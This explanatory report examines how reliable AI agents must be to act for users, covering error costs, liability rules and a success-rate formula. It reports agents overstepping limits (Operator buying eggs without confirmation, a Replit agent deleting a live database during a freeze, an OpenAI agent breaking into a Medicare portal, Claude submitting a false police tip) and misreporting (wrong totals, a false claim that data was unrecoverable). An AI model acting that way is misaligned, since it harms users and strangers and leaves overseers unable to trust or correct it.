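# How reliable an AI agent must be to act for its users, and why costly errors favour narrow products

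## What reliability means for an agent that acts for someone

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a web browser, an account or a database. If a user asks about dinner on Friday, a chatbot replies with a list of restaurants, while an agent can open a booking site, choose a table and reserve it. Several companies now offer agents that shop, book travel, send email, edit files and make payments for their users.

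By late 2026 many people had tried such agents, but little money passed through them. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse, Meta's personal agent, in the six weeks after its release on 8 September 2026, and a quarter of them use it daily, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The payment company Stripe recorded only $20 million in orders from agents over the Black Friday weekend, according to *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Over the same days a year earlier, it recorded $40 billion in payments of all kinds.

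### The Operator purchase

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent that worked in its own web browser by looking at pages, clicking and typing. OpenAI wrote in its launch post, *Introducing Operator* (2025), that Operator should ask users for approval before finalising any significant action, such as submitting an order. The model's written instructions, excerpted by Willison in *ChatGPT Operator system prompt*, also required a final confirmation before the last step of any task with external side effects, including purchases.

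Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, tried Operator for a week soon after its launch. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he described asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. He logged in to his grocery-delivery accounts so that it could search them, and did not think about the credit cards saved there. Operator found eggs for $5.99 at a shop with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. It moved on to another service, Instacart, and Fowler walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. The AI Incident Database, a public register of AI failures, dates the incident to 7 February 2025.

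Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, more than double the price at the other shop. With a $3 tip, a $3 priority fee, $7.99 for delivery, $4 in service fees and 25 cents for a bag, the order came to $31.43. Operator never asked for permission. It reported the purchase afterwards but gave the total as $19.68, probably because Instacart's checkout page obscured some of the fees. OpenAI told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining why Operator "occasionally doesn't send confirmations", and had begun to tighten the confirmation requirements and improve detection of ambiguous situations in which the model should ask the user.

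OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety document that accompanied the launch, had already reported how often Operator skips a confirmation. In a test on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action, Operator asked for confirmation 92% of the time on average when it was needed, so it skipped about one in twelve. A skipped confirmation does no harm when the action is the one the user wanted. Fowler's trouble came from two failures at once. Operator treated a request to search as a request to buy, and it did not ask for the confirmation that should have exposed the misunderstanding.

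### How an action differs from an answer

Operator made a milder mistake in another of Fowler's tests that week. He asked it to look in his Comcast account for a cheaper internet plan, and it reported one for $13 a month. That seemed too low to Fowler, who was paying $68, so he checked the browser window himself. The page offered a plan for $13 *less* than his current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign. When Fowler asked for the full price with taxes and fees, Operator got it right and also found in the fine print that the price would rise by $16 after an introductory period.

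Operator misread a price in both episodes. In the Comcast case, the misreading produced only an answer, which could have no effect until Fowler acted on it, so he had time to doubt it. In the Instacart case, the charge was on his card before he knew there was a decision to make.

Some actions are also hard or impossible to undo. A user can eat eggs they didn't want, but they can't unsend an email that the wrong person has read. And the agent acts in the user's name. Operator used Fowler's account, address and card, so Instacart had no obvious reason to doubt that the order was his.

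OpenAI's own tests give some idea of how ordinary such mistakes were. Before adding safeguards, the company ran the model on 100 prompts that resembled the tasks it expected from users, such as purchases and email management, and found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight took a few minutes to reverse. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two cases in which the model wrongly removed email labels in bulk, a medication reminder with the wrong date, and a wrong item in a food order. The sample is small, so the true rate for prompts of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 21%, and the list of errors is more informative than the count. The medication reminder involved no money, but it is probably the mistake with the most potential for harm.

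### Two agents with the same success rate

*Capability* is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Developers usually report it as an average success rate on a test. In autumn 2026, the card network Visa tested 22 personal agents on 15 shopping trips each, for a television, a laptop and a hair appliance. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or did not know what to ask, such as whether the television had to be suitable for gaming.

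A shopper can conclude from that figure that agents can do the job but often fail at it. The figure does not show whether an agent that chose well once would choose well again, which purchases tend to go wrong, or how bad the wrong ones are. These are matters of *reliability*, which is how consistently and predictably an agent does a task correctly, and how limited the harm is when it does not.

Suppose a household has ten equally frequent kinds of errand and can choose between two agents. Agent A completes nine kinds every time and always fails at the tenth, say orders that involve a discount code. Agent B fails at random on one errand in ten, whatever the kind. Both succeed about 90% of the time, so a test that reports only the average will give them about the same score.

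The household with agent A notices after a few failures that A fails on orders with discount codes, and places those orders by hand. A does everything else without failing, so nobody needs to check its work. The household with agent B can't do the same, because every errand carries a one-in-ten risk of failure, even errands that B has done correctly many times. The only way to catch B's ten failures is to check all 100 results. The chance that B gets through ten errands in a row without a failure is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study of how to measure these properties, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object to average accuracy partly because it does not distinguish an agent that fails predictably on particular tasks from one that fails randomly at the same rate.

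Agent A's advantage depends on the household noticing its failures. If A wrongly reports that it has paid a bill and no one checks, it will make the same mistake every month, whereas B would have paid correctly nine months out of ten. Actual agents fall between the two. They nearly always manage some tasks and nearly always fail others, and their success at the rest depends largely on chance. The pattern of failures also doesn't show how severe they are. An agent that stops and reports that it could not book a table and one that books it for the wrong evening have both failed, but only the second leaves the user with a mistake to correct.

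Engineers describe very high success rates in *nines*. Three nines is 99.9%, or one failure in 1,000 attempts, and five nines is 99.999%, or one in 100,000. Each extra nine cuts failures to a tenth. An agent's *scope* is the set of task types and actions it may attempt, narrow if there are few and broad if there are many. Operator's scope was broad, since it could use most websites, but OpenAI excluded some tasks, including banking transactions and buying or selling stocks.

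When the first household stopped giving agent A discount-code orders, leaving nine of the ten kinds of errand, the agent's success rate rose from 90% to 100% even though the agent itself had not improved. Dropping one kind of errand would not help agent B, which succeeds 90% of the time whichever errands it is given. Narrowing an agent's scope makes it more reliable only to the extent that its failures cluster in tasks that someone can identify in advance and leave out.

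### Work that a person reviews

How much a given failure rate matters depends on what happens to the agent's output next. A programmer who uses a coding assistant can review the suggested code and reject it before it goes into the product, but a refund issued by a customer-service agent takes effect without that check. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish systems that assist a person from systems whose output is the final act. They credit human review for the wide adoption of coding assistants, whose reliability is far from perfect. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

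The same product can do unreviewed work at one step and reviewed work at the next. Operator searched, compared prices and filled carts without review; its instructions were not to ask before adding items to a cart. Before the purchase itself, it was meant to ask for confirmation so that the user could review the order. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from the model's mistakes by about 90%. On some sensitive sites, such as email services, Operator also paused whenever the user became inactive or left the page.

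The missing confirmation was worse because Fowler could reasonably believe that he was reviewing Operator's work. Someone who knows that an agent will buy without asking can stay at the screen or withhold the card details. Fowler had been promised that Operator would ask for approval, and he left the room while it worked. Review also protects a user only against mistakes the reviewer can see, and a confirmation might not have shown Fowler the right price. Operator later reported the total as $19.68. If it had asked him to approve that figure, he would have had to open the checkout page himself to discover the other $11.75.

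### The argument for narrow products

The argument that costly errors favour narrow products combines three claims. One is that consequential actions need very high success rates. In *New Paper*, a plain-language post about the Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say that autonomous work in high-stakes settings requires three to five nines of reliability (99.9% to 99.999%). They doubt that agents built on language models are on track to reach it, and expect going from 90% to 99% to be about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%, and so on. They present the range as their view, without a calculation, and it applies only to high-stakes work. Someone using an agent to buy eggs could tolerate a much lower success rate than someone using one to run an industrial plant.

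Some people also say that a failure early in use can lose the user for good. Fowler's unwanted purchase came in his first week with Operator, and people are wary of agents even before anything has gone wrong. According to figures in Wahba, 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. That wariness is weak evidence about what people do after a failure, though. Stripe's head of economic research told the New York Times (quoted in Landymore) that consumers who shop through agents seem to like it and to be coming back.

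The third claim, that a builder should start with few kinds of task, follows from these two. Each added kind of task needs its own evidence of a high success rate and creates another chance of the failure that drives a user away. The inference is plausible but not certain. It assumes that failures cluster by task, as agent A's do, and that confirmations and refunds cannot make the remaining mistakes tolerable. Muse does not fit the argument well, because Meta gave the agent a broad scope from the start, with browsing, email, travel and shopping, and millions of people still set it up.

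The rest of this report uses four invented tasks as its worked example: a user asks an agent to reorder the week's groceries, book a restaurant table, book a non-refundable flight, and pay a bill. All four can be done through a browser with much the same skills, and all end in an action in the user's name, but the consequences of a mistake differ. The wrong brand of milk is an irritation, and a phone call will usually cancel a table. A flight on the wrong date may cost the whole fare. A payment to the wrong party can be worse still, and OpenAI placed the transfer of a large sum to the wrong party at the severe end of its range of model mistakes. ChatGPT's agent mode, which replaced Operator in July 2025, also refused bank transfers, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard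 and lets agents complete payments within limits the customer sets.

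## Listing what each kind of mistake costs and who pays

Anyone deciding whether to give a task to an agent needs to know how much harm a failure would do. The *loss from a failure* (L) is that harm, including the work of correcting the mistake. In most tasks, L depends on the mistake. An agent that pays bills can pay one late, pay one twice or send the money to a stranger, and the losses differ greatly. It therefore helps to list the possible mistakes before estimating the loss from failure in general.

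Engineers have made such lists since the late 1940s, calling the method *failure mode and effects analysis*. For each mistake an agent could make, the list needs to record how large the loss is, whether anyone can reverse the mistake, how long it takes someone to notice it, and who bears the loss (the user, the provider that runs the agent, the merchant or a stranger).

### Finding the mistakes

It is safer to build the list from the agent's permissions than from its task, because a list that starts from the task tends to contain only the mistakes people already associate with that task. The builder goes through every action that changes something outside the agent, such as submitting a form, sending a message, making a payment or deleting data. For each action, the builder asks what happens if the agent acts twice, acts when nobody asked, reports an action it never took, or picks the wrong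 item, amount, date or recipient.

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, entered a false tip about an unsolved homicide in a form on a Philadelphia police page. Anthropic had asked the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report, the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone in the area who matched the description, although the site contained no description of the perpetrator.

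Anthropic's instructions left the model to decide whether submitting a given form was destructive. A list of actions would have had a row for submitting forms, and whoever filled it in would have had to consider what kinds of form a random web page might contain.

### Scoring each mistake

A loss includes both money and time. If a user values an hour at $30, twenty minutes on the phone to a restaurant is a $10 loss. Losses to other people count too, even if the user never sees them.

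The score should reflect the harm a mistake could plausibly have caused, as well as the harm it did cause. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) could therefore describe the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. But Anthropic had no control over the spam filter. If the tip had reached a detective, it could have wasted days of work or raised a family's hopes for nothing.

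Whether a mistake can be undone depends as much on the system the agent works in as on the agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service whose agent builds software from plain-language instructions. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies, during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. It then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered it himself. Lemkin said afterwards that he should have challenged the agent's account. Builders can avoid this mistake by testing the undo function themselves before they write "reversible" or "irreversible" in the list.

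Replit's chief executive offered Lemkin a refund, according to SFist (2025), and the company began to separate development databases from live ones. If the agent deletes a database, it is now more likely to be a development one, whose loss would do little harm, though the change doesn't make a deletion any less likely.

A mistake can go unnoticed for a long time even when the provider has a complete record. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents released in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training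 and test runs. OpenAI emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The agency's staff first saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, so the intrusion itself may have done little damage. The delay caused OpenAI further trouble. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised for both the access and its response, and its chief strategy officer had to answer to Australian lawmakers in October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reported. Anthropic also took 72 days to notice the false police tip, which it found in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Philadelphia's police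 called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

The Medicare and police incidents are evidence of how long an agent's mistakes can go unnoticed. Both happened in internal runs that the companies had strong reasons to watch, yet the companies took weeks to find the problem. A household that never opens its agent's activity log may take longer. Because the runs were internal, the incidents don't show how often a consumer product would do such things.

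The later a user notices a mistake, the harder it is to reverse and the more times the agent can repeat it. US rules require airlines to let customers either cancel without penalty or hold a fare for 24 hours, provided they book directly and at least a week before departure. A booking for the wrong date may therefore cost the user nothing if they read the confirmation email that evening, but the whole fare if they read it a few days later. If an agent sends a monthly payment to the wrong account and the user takes three months to notice, the mistake costs three payments.

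The last column, who bears the loss, often needs two names. A user may pay first and then get a refund from a merchant, and the merchant may have a contract that lets it recover the money from the agent's provider. Whoever pays first has to try to get the money back, and some people will give up.

### The list for the four tasks

Suppose the weekly groceries cost $80, the flight $400 and the bill $200, and the user values an hour at $30. The figures below are invented, but a builder could replace them with real ones from refund records, support requests and merchants' terms.

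| Task and mistake | Loss (L) | Can anyone reverse it? | When someone notices | Who pays first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries: wrong brand of milk | $5 | Partly, if the shop gives a refund | On delivery | User |
| Groceries: same order placed twice | $40 | Yes, until the shop packs it | Confirmation email or delivery | User |
| Groceries: a substitute contains an allergen | $5 if someone reads the label, a medical emergency if not | No, once someone has eaten it | At the meal | Whoever eats it |
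| Restaurant: wrong evening | $10 | Yes, until that evening | Reminder message, or at the door | User |
| Restaurant: a spare booking left in place | $50 | Yes, until the cancellation deadline | When the no-show fee arrives | User, or the restaurant if it charges no fee |
| Flight: wrong date | $400 | Often within 24 hours, rarely after | Confirmation email, or weeks later | User |
| Flight: connection too short to make | $600 | Often within 24 hours, rarely after | At the airport | User |
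| Bill: unpaid but reported as paid | $35 | Yes, apart from the late fee | Next statement | User |
| Bill: paid into the wrong account | $230 | Only if the recipient or bank cooperates | When the biller complains | User |

The typical loss is small for groceries and large for flights, as most people would expect. Ranking the tasks by worst loss gives a less intuitive order, because groceries have the only row with a mistake that could kill someone. A builder could handle that mistake separately, for example by forbidding substitutions for any household that has listed an allergy, without changing the rest of the task.

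The short connection is an example from *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Goodwin. The agent follows every instruction but books a one-hour connection in which the passenger has to clear customs and check in bags again. Nobody had told the agent that the ticket must be usable. This mistake belongs on the list because a test that compares the booking with the instructions would count it as a success.

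### Why the average loss misleads

Reducing each task's rows to one average can hide rare, expensive failures. Suppose that, out of every 100 failures by a bill-paying agent, 99 cost the user $5 each in time, and one sends a $5,000 tuition payment to the wrong account. The 100 failures cost $5,495 in total, an average of about $55, but no single failure costs close to that amount.

The average is also hard to measure. If the builder has seen only 50 failures, there is a 60% chance (0.99 to the fiftieth power) that none of them was the large kind. The builder will then put the average loss at $5, when the true figure is $55. If one of the 50 was a large one, the estimate will be about $105. No sample of 50 failures can produce an estimate near $55. It's better to estimate the cost of the rare mistake directly, from the largest payment the agent can make, than to wait for one to turn up in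 the data.

Weighting mistakes by severity can still understate the worst ones. Rabanser and colleagues compute a safety score by multiplying how often an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of its violations, then subtracting the result from one. They give a low-severity violation a weight of 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1. An agent with low-severity violations in 4% of tasks therefore gets the same score, 0.99, as an agent with high-severity violations in 1% of tasks. The highest weight is four times the lowest, while the losses in the bill-paying example differ by a factor of 1,000. Because averages can hide rare disasters, the researchers leave safety out of their overall reliability score and treat any decline in safety as a separate, hard constraint.

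How much the average matters also depends on who pays. A provider that covers 100,000 failures a year will pay for roughly 1,000 of the large ones, and can budget $55 per failure with some confidence. A family that loses its tuition money and has to cover the loss itself bears the full amount, whatever the average is. The provider's budget also depends on failures being independent. If a bank changes its payment page and the agent misreads it for every customer in the same week, the provider may face a year's worth of large losses at once.

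### When the agent makes a contract

No law in force in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom deals specifically with purchases by AI agents, according to *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, which helps merchants fight disputed charges. Courts and banks therefore have to apply older rules, and the results depend heavily on whose agent made the mistake.

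A business will usually be held responsible for its own system's mistakes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a chatbot on the airline's website had told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling after a grandmother's death, that customers could claim a reduced bereavement fare after buying the ticket. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that, found negligent misrepresentation, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, and the chatbot only answered a question and took no action. Still, a restaurant whose booking agent promises free cancellation would have trouble arguing that only the agent was responsible for the promise.

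The main American text on agents that act for the customer is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted. It defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to initiate or respond to transactions without a person's review. Under section 14, electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew of their actions or the resulting terms. The official comments treat such an agent as a tool and hold whoever uses it responsible for the results. So if a user's agent buys the wrong flight from an airline's website, the airline has a good case that the user entered a contract.

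Section 10 gives some relief for errors, but it fits this situation poorly. It lets an individual escape a transaction if they made an error in dealing with someone else's electronic agent and that agent gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. The individual must report the error promptly and return what they received without having benefited from it. This plainly helps a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a website with no review page. It's much less clear that it helps when the person's own agent typed the 11, since no individual made that error. A shop whose checkout lets the agent review the order can also say it offered a chance to correct the error.

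Another part of section 10, which may become more useful, covers parties who have agreed on a procedure for detecting errors. If only one party follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error the procedure would have caught. For example, a shop and an agent provider could agree that every order above $200 needs a second message confirming the date and quantity. If the shop then shipped an order with the wrong date or quantity without waiting for that message, the user's side could avoid the effect of the error. Under the Act, errors outside these provisions are subject to the ordinary law of mistake and whatever contract the parties made.

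### When the agent pays

Who pays for a mistake can depend more on the payment method than on the mistake itself. In the United States, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, including debit card payments. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that a person other than the consumer initiates without actual authority, and from which the consumer gets no benefit (reproduced in BankersOnline's *Part 1005*). The definition excludes transfers by a person to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access. If that person goes beyond what the consumer allowed, the consumer is "fully liable" until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission, according to the official *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US consumer finance regulator.

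The comment gives a family member and a co-worker as examples, and lawyers disagree about whether an AI agent falls into the same category. Goodwin considers it largely settled that the user, not the bank, is responsible for whatever follows from giving credentials to a human or an AI. The CBA, the trade association for American consumer banks, says it is uncertain how existing consumer protection rules apply to agents. Dickinson Bradshaw (2026), another law firm, warns that banks may unwittingly end up covering agents' mistakes, because they can be liable for incorrect transfers as well as unauthorised ones.

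Goodwin's reading seems more likely to be right for an ordinary mistake. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, so the software probably isn't one. But that does little to help the user. If the agent is only the user's tool, then the user made the transfer. If the relevant person is the company that runs the agent, then the user gave that company access. The bank would also say that it made no error, because it sent the sum it was told to send. A user has a stronger case if they never knowingly gave the agent access to the account. No regulator has settled the question, and Chargeflow found no CFPB guidance on AI agents in November 2026.

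If the agent sends $200 from a bank account to the wrong recipient and the transfer counts as authorised, the user loses $200 unless the recipient returns it. If it counts as unauthorised and the user reports it within two business days, the user is liable for only $50 and the bank covers the other $150. A user who reports it later can be liable for up to $500, and one who misses the 60-day deadline after a statement has unlimited liability for transfers made after that deadline.

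Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which protects the user better in practice. It treats a payment as authorised if whoever made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. According to Goodwin, this standard arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. Operator's purchase of eggs with the user's own account and card could well have met it. But Regulation Z also lets consumers dispute goods that they did not accept or that the seller did not deliver as agreed. When such a dispute succeeds, the merchant usually bears the loss. Goodwin expects that some users who merely dislike the agent's choice will claim a delivery problem. The right to dispute is less useful when an agent books the wrong flight, because the airline delivered the ticket that the agent ordered.

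Wire transfers offer the least protection. Under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a bank and its customer can agree on a security procedure. If the bank follows that procedure in good faith, the customer generally has to accept the payment even if nobody authorised it. A builder who wants to limit what users can lose might therefore let the agent pay by credit card but not by wire.

In Britain, by contrast, payment providers usually bear the loss from an unauthorised payment unless the customer acted with fraud or gross negligence, according to a legal analysis that Chargeflow cites. The open question is again whether a particular purchase fell within the customer's consent. The Treasury closed a consultation on payments by agents in October 2026 and had not published its response by mid-November.

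### Card networks and terms of use

According to Chargeflow's summary, section 4.1.23.10 of Visa's rules of 24 October 2026 makes the cardholder responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider", Visa's name for the company that lets the agent pay. The provider must obtain the cardholder's consent before it stores card details, act only on criteria the cardholder has set, give each instruction an expiry date, and keep order confirmations available for at least 120 days. Visa has created no separate procedure for disputes about agents. Mastercard's rules require a verifiable agent and clear evidence of what the user intended, but do not settle who is liable.

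A network's rules cannot override a cardholder's statutory rights, and Goodwin points out that a provider that follows those rules may still face claims from users for breach of contract or for exceeding its authority. Such a claim would depend on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist, most of which the provider holds.

The contract between user and provider usually favours the provider. The terms of use that OpenAI applied outside Europe when it launched Operator limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. For someone paying $20 a month, the limit is at most $240, which is less than the cost of the wrong flight. The terms also told users to check output for accuracy before relying on it, which is hard when the output is a completed purchase. Consumer law may override some of these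 limits, and they don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as the Philadelphia police.

### Product liability in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and makes the manufacturer liable for harm from a defect even if the victim cannot prove negligence. The manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. The victim still has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a single mistake may not be enough to show that.

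The directive covers death and injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use professionally, but not purely financial loss. Applied to the four tasks, it could give a household a claim if a defective agent ordered food that caused an allergic reaction, but not if the agent wasted $400 on the wrong flight. A family might also have a claim if its agent deleted the family's photographs. A business in Lemkin's position would not, because it used its database professionally.

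Article 26 of the draft Digital Fairness Act, which the European Commission published on 11 November 2026, would let consumers choose whether an agent must confirm every contract, only some contracts or none. Chargeflow reports that consumers would keep their rights even if they chose none. The proposal excludes financial services and would not apply until at least a year after adoption. In the United States, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission said in September that this was not the time for new laws on agents, but warned companies not to use agents to avoid blame.

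### How the payer changes the design

For most purchases by a consumer's own agent, the user initially pays for a mistake and often ends up bearing the cost, so the provider has less reason to prevent it. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 flight bookings a year, earns its provider $5 on each, and books the wrong date once in 200 times, at a cost of $400 per error. The provider could add a confirmation screen that catches 90% of these errors but annoys people enough to lose 3% of bookings.

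| | Provider earns without the screen | Provider earns with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| User pays for errors | $500,000 | $485,000 |
| Provider pays for errors | $300,000 | $465,600 |

The screen cuts the total cost of errors from $200,000 to $19,400, regardless of who pays. Adding it gains $165,600 for a provider that covers the errors, but loses $15,000 for one that leaves them to users. Goodwin describes the same conflict when it considers making users review the terms before each purchase, which would reduce risk but make the product less attractive.

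A provider that doesn't pay for errors may still want to prevent them to keep its customers. The screen prevents about 450 errors, so it covers its $15,000 cost if each error would have lost the provider about $33 in future income, or roughly seven bookings. Whether errors lose that much business depends on how users behave, not on the law.

The same reasoning applies to which tasks a provider offers. Suppose the provider earns 50 cents on each bill the agent pays, the agent fails once in 100 payments, and the average loss is the $55 from the earlier example. Mistakes then cost about 55 cents per payment on average. If the provider covers them, it loses about 5 cents per payment and should drop the task. If users cover them, the provider keeps its 50 cents and has little reason to stop. Costly errors therefore push a provider toward a narrow product mainly when the provider bears the cost.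 Otherwise, the pressure has to come from users refusing to give the agent the task, and they may not know enough about the risk to do so.

A provider can also limit a task instead of dropping it. If it refuses to pay any bill above $500, the worst loss in the example falls from $5,000 to $500 and the average loss from $55 to about $10. Mistakes then cost 10 cents per payment, so the task is profitable again even for a provider that covers every error.

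If the provider had to cover every loss, users would have less reason to give clear instructions or read confirmations, and some would blame the agent for purchases they regretted. The provider could instead cover errors it is well placed to prevent, such as booking a flight for the wrong date, and leave users to pay when they change their minds.

Mistakes that harm strangers have the least influence on an agent's design. An agent that books tables at three restaurants and cancels two at the last minute serves its user well. If the restaurants charge no cancellation fee, neither the user nor the agent's provider pays for the empty seats.

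## Calculating the success rate a task requires

Once a builder has estimated the loss from a failure (L), a short calculation gives the success rate the agent needs. Let p be the agent's success rate and c the price of each attempt, including any time the user spends giving instructions. The *value of a success* (B) is what the user gains, in money or time, when the agent completes the task correctly. On average, an attempt brings the user pB from successes, loses (1 − p)L through failures, and costs c either way. If not delegating counts as zero, the agent is worth using when

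pB − (1 − p)L > c

Adding L to both sides and collecting the terms in p gives p(B + L) > L + c, so

p > (L + c) / (B + L)

The right-hand side is the *required success rate*, the lowest success rate at which handing the task to the agent is worth more than not doing so.

### The rule applied to the four tasks

Suppose the agent is free (c = 0) and the user values an hour at $30, as before. The agent saves ten minutes on the groceries, twenty on the restaurant, fifty on the flight and four on the bill. For the groceries and the restaurant, L is a rough average over the mistakes listed earlier. For the flight, L is the worst mistake listed, a connection too short to make. For the bill, the agent sends a payment of almost $2,000, such as a month's rent, to a stranger, and the user never recovers it. This bill is larger than the $200 one used earlier.

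| Task | B | L | Required success rate | Failures the user can afford | Average result with a 90% agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groceries | $5 | $15 | 75% | 1 in 4 | Gain of $3 |
| Restaurant | $10 | $20 | 67% | 1 in 3 | Gain of $7 |
| Flight | $25 | $600 | 96% | 1 in 25 | Loss of $37.50 |
| Bill | $2 | $2,000 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 | Loss of $198.20 |

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time is therefore reliable enough for two of the tasks and much too unreliable for the other two. When the agent is free, the required success rate depends only on the ratio of L to B. A failed restaurant booking costs more than a failed grocery order, but the booking requires a lower success rate because a successful one is worth twice as much.

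The highest failure rate a user can accept is B/(B + L). When L is far larger than B, this is close to B/L, which is easier to calculate mentally. For the bill, B/L is $2/$2,000, or one failure in 1,000. For the flight, it gives 4.2% instead of 4%, and for groceries it is too inaccurate to use. Once L is much larger than B, each tenfold increase in L adds about one nine to the required success rate.

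The calculated success rate is only as accurate as the estimate of L. If the agent's only mistake is to leave bills unpaid and report them as paid, at a cost of $35, the required rate is 94.6%. If its mistake is to send a $200 payment to the wrong account, at a cost of $230, the required rate is 99.1%. A builder who quotes a single required rate for "paying bills" has probably not decided which bills and mistakes it covers.

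An agent's price matters most when a success is worth little. If the agent charges $1 per task, the required success rate for the flight rises only from 96% to 96.2%. For the bill, the agent is now worth using only if it fails at most once in 2,000 tasks, because the fee is half of the $2 that a success is worth. At a fee of $2 or more, even a perfect agent would not be worth using for the bill.

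The same arithmetic shows when to pay for a better agent. Each percentage point of success is worth (B + L)/100, or $6.25 per flight, so a model that costs $1 more per booking pays for itself if it raises the success rate by 0.16 points. For groceries, it would have to raise the rate by five points. Zellinger and Thomson (2025) made this kind of comparison in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, using six language models on difficult mathematics questions. If delay cost nothing, reasoning models, which are slower and cost more to run, were the better choice once a mistake cost more than one cent. If delay cost $10 a minute, a mistake had to cost $10 before they were the better choice. They conclude that anyone automating meaningful work should typically use the most powerful model available.

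### Comparing the agent with a fallible person

The calculation so far treats the alternative to the agent as free of errors. But people also book the wrong date and mistype account numbers. Suppose a person makes mistakes at rate h and the agent at rate e, each mistake costs L, and the agent saves time worth T whether or not it makes a mistake. The person's mistakes cost hL on average. The agent's cost eL, less the T it saves. The agent is the better choice when eL − T is less than hL, or

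e − h < T/L

The agent's error rate can therefore exceed the user's by at most T/L. For the flight, T/L is $25 divided by $600, or about 4.2 percentage points. A user who books the wrong flight once in 100 times could accept an agent that does so five times in 100. For the bill, the margin is only 0.1 points. If the user would misdirect one payment in 1,000, the agent may misdirect two, so it needs a success rate of 99.8% instead of 99.9%.

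As L grows, the margin shrinks towards zero, and the choice depends almost entirely on who makes fewer mistakes. Costly errors are a reason to withhold the task if the agent makes more, and a reason to hand it over if the agent makes fewer. Alpay and Alpay (2025), in *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency*, derive a similar threshold for choosing between an agent and a chatbot. In their model, an agent that is more reliable but takes more of the user's time is worth using only where failures are costly enough. This algebra is not evidence about any particular agent, but it does imply that costly errors favour narrow products only for tasks on which the agent is worse than whoever would otherwise do them.

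Builders often don't know h. For medical diagnosis, Zellinger and Thomson assume about one error in 100, based on an estimate that one adult in 20 experiences a diagnostic error each year. A travel company could measure how often customers correct a booking soon after making it, though this would miss the mistakes that nobody notices. The cost of a mistake may also depend on who made the booking. A person who typed in the wrong date may remember it and catch the error the same evening, while a user who delegated the booking never saw the date.

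If the alternative to an agent is a paid worker, the calculation must also include the worker's fee. *UpBench* (2025), a test of agents on labour-market tasks, compares the options by multiplying each option's success rate by the value of the task and subtracting the option's cost. By this measure, an AI working alone is best for low-value tasks, a person is best for very valuable or risky ones, and a combination of the two is best in between. For example, if a worker succeeds 99% of the time for $20 and an agent succeeds 90% of the time for $1, the worker is the better choice once the task is worth more than about $211. This assumes that a failure earns nothing but causes no further loss. If each failure also costs $100, the threshold falls to about $111.

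### Chow's rule for declining to decide

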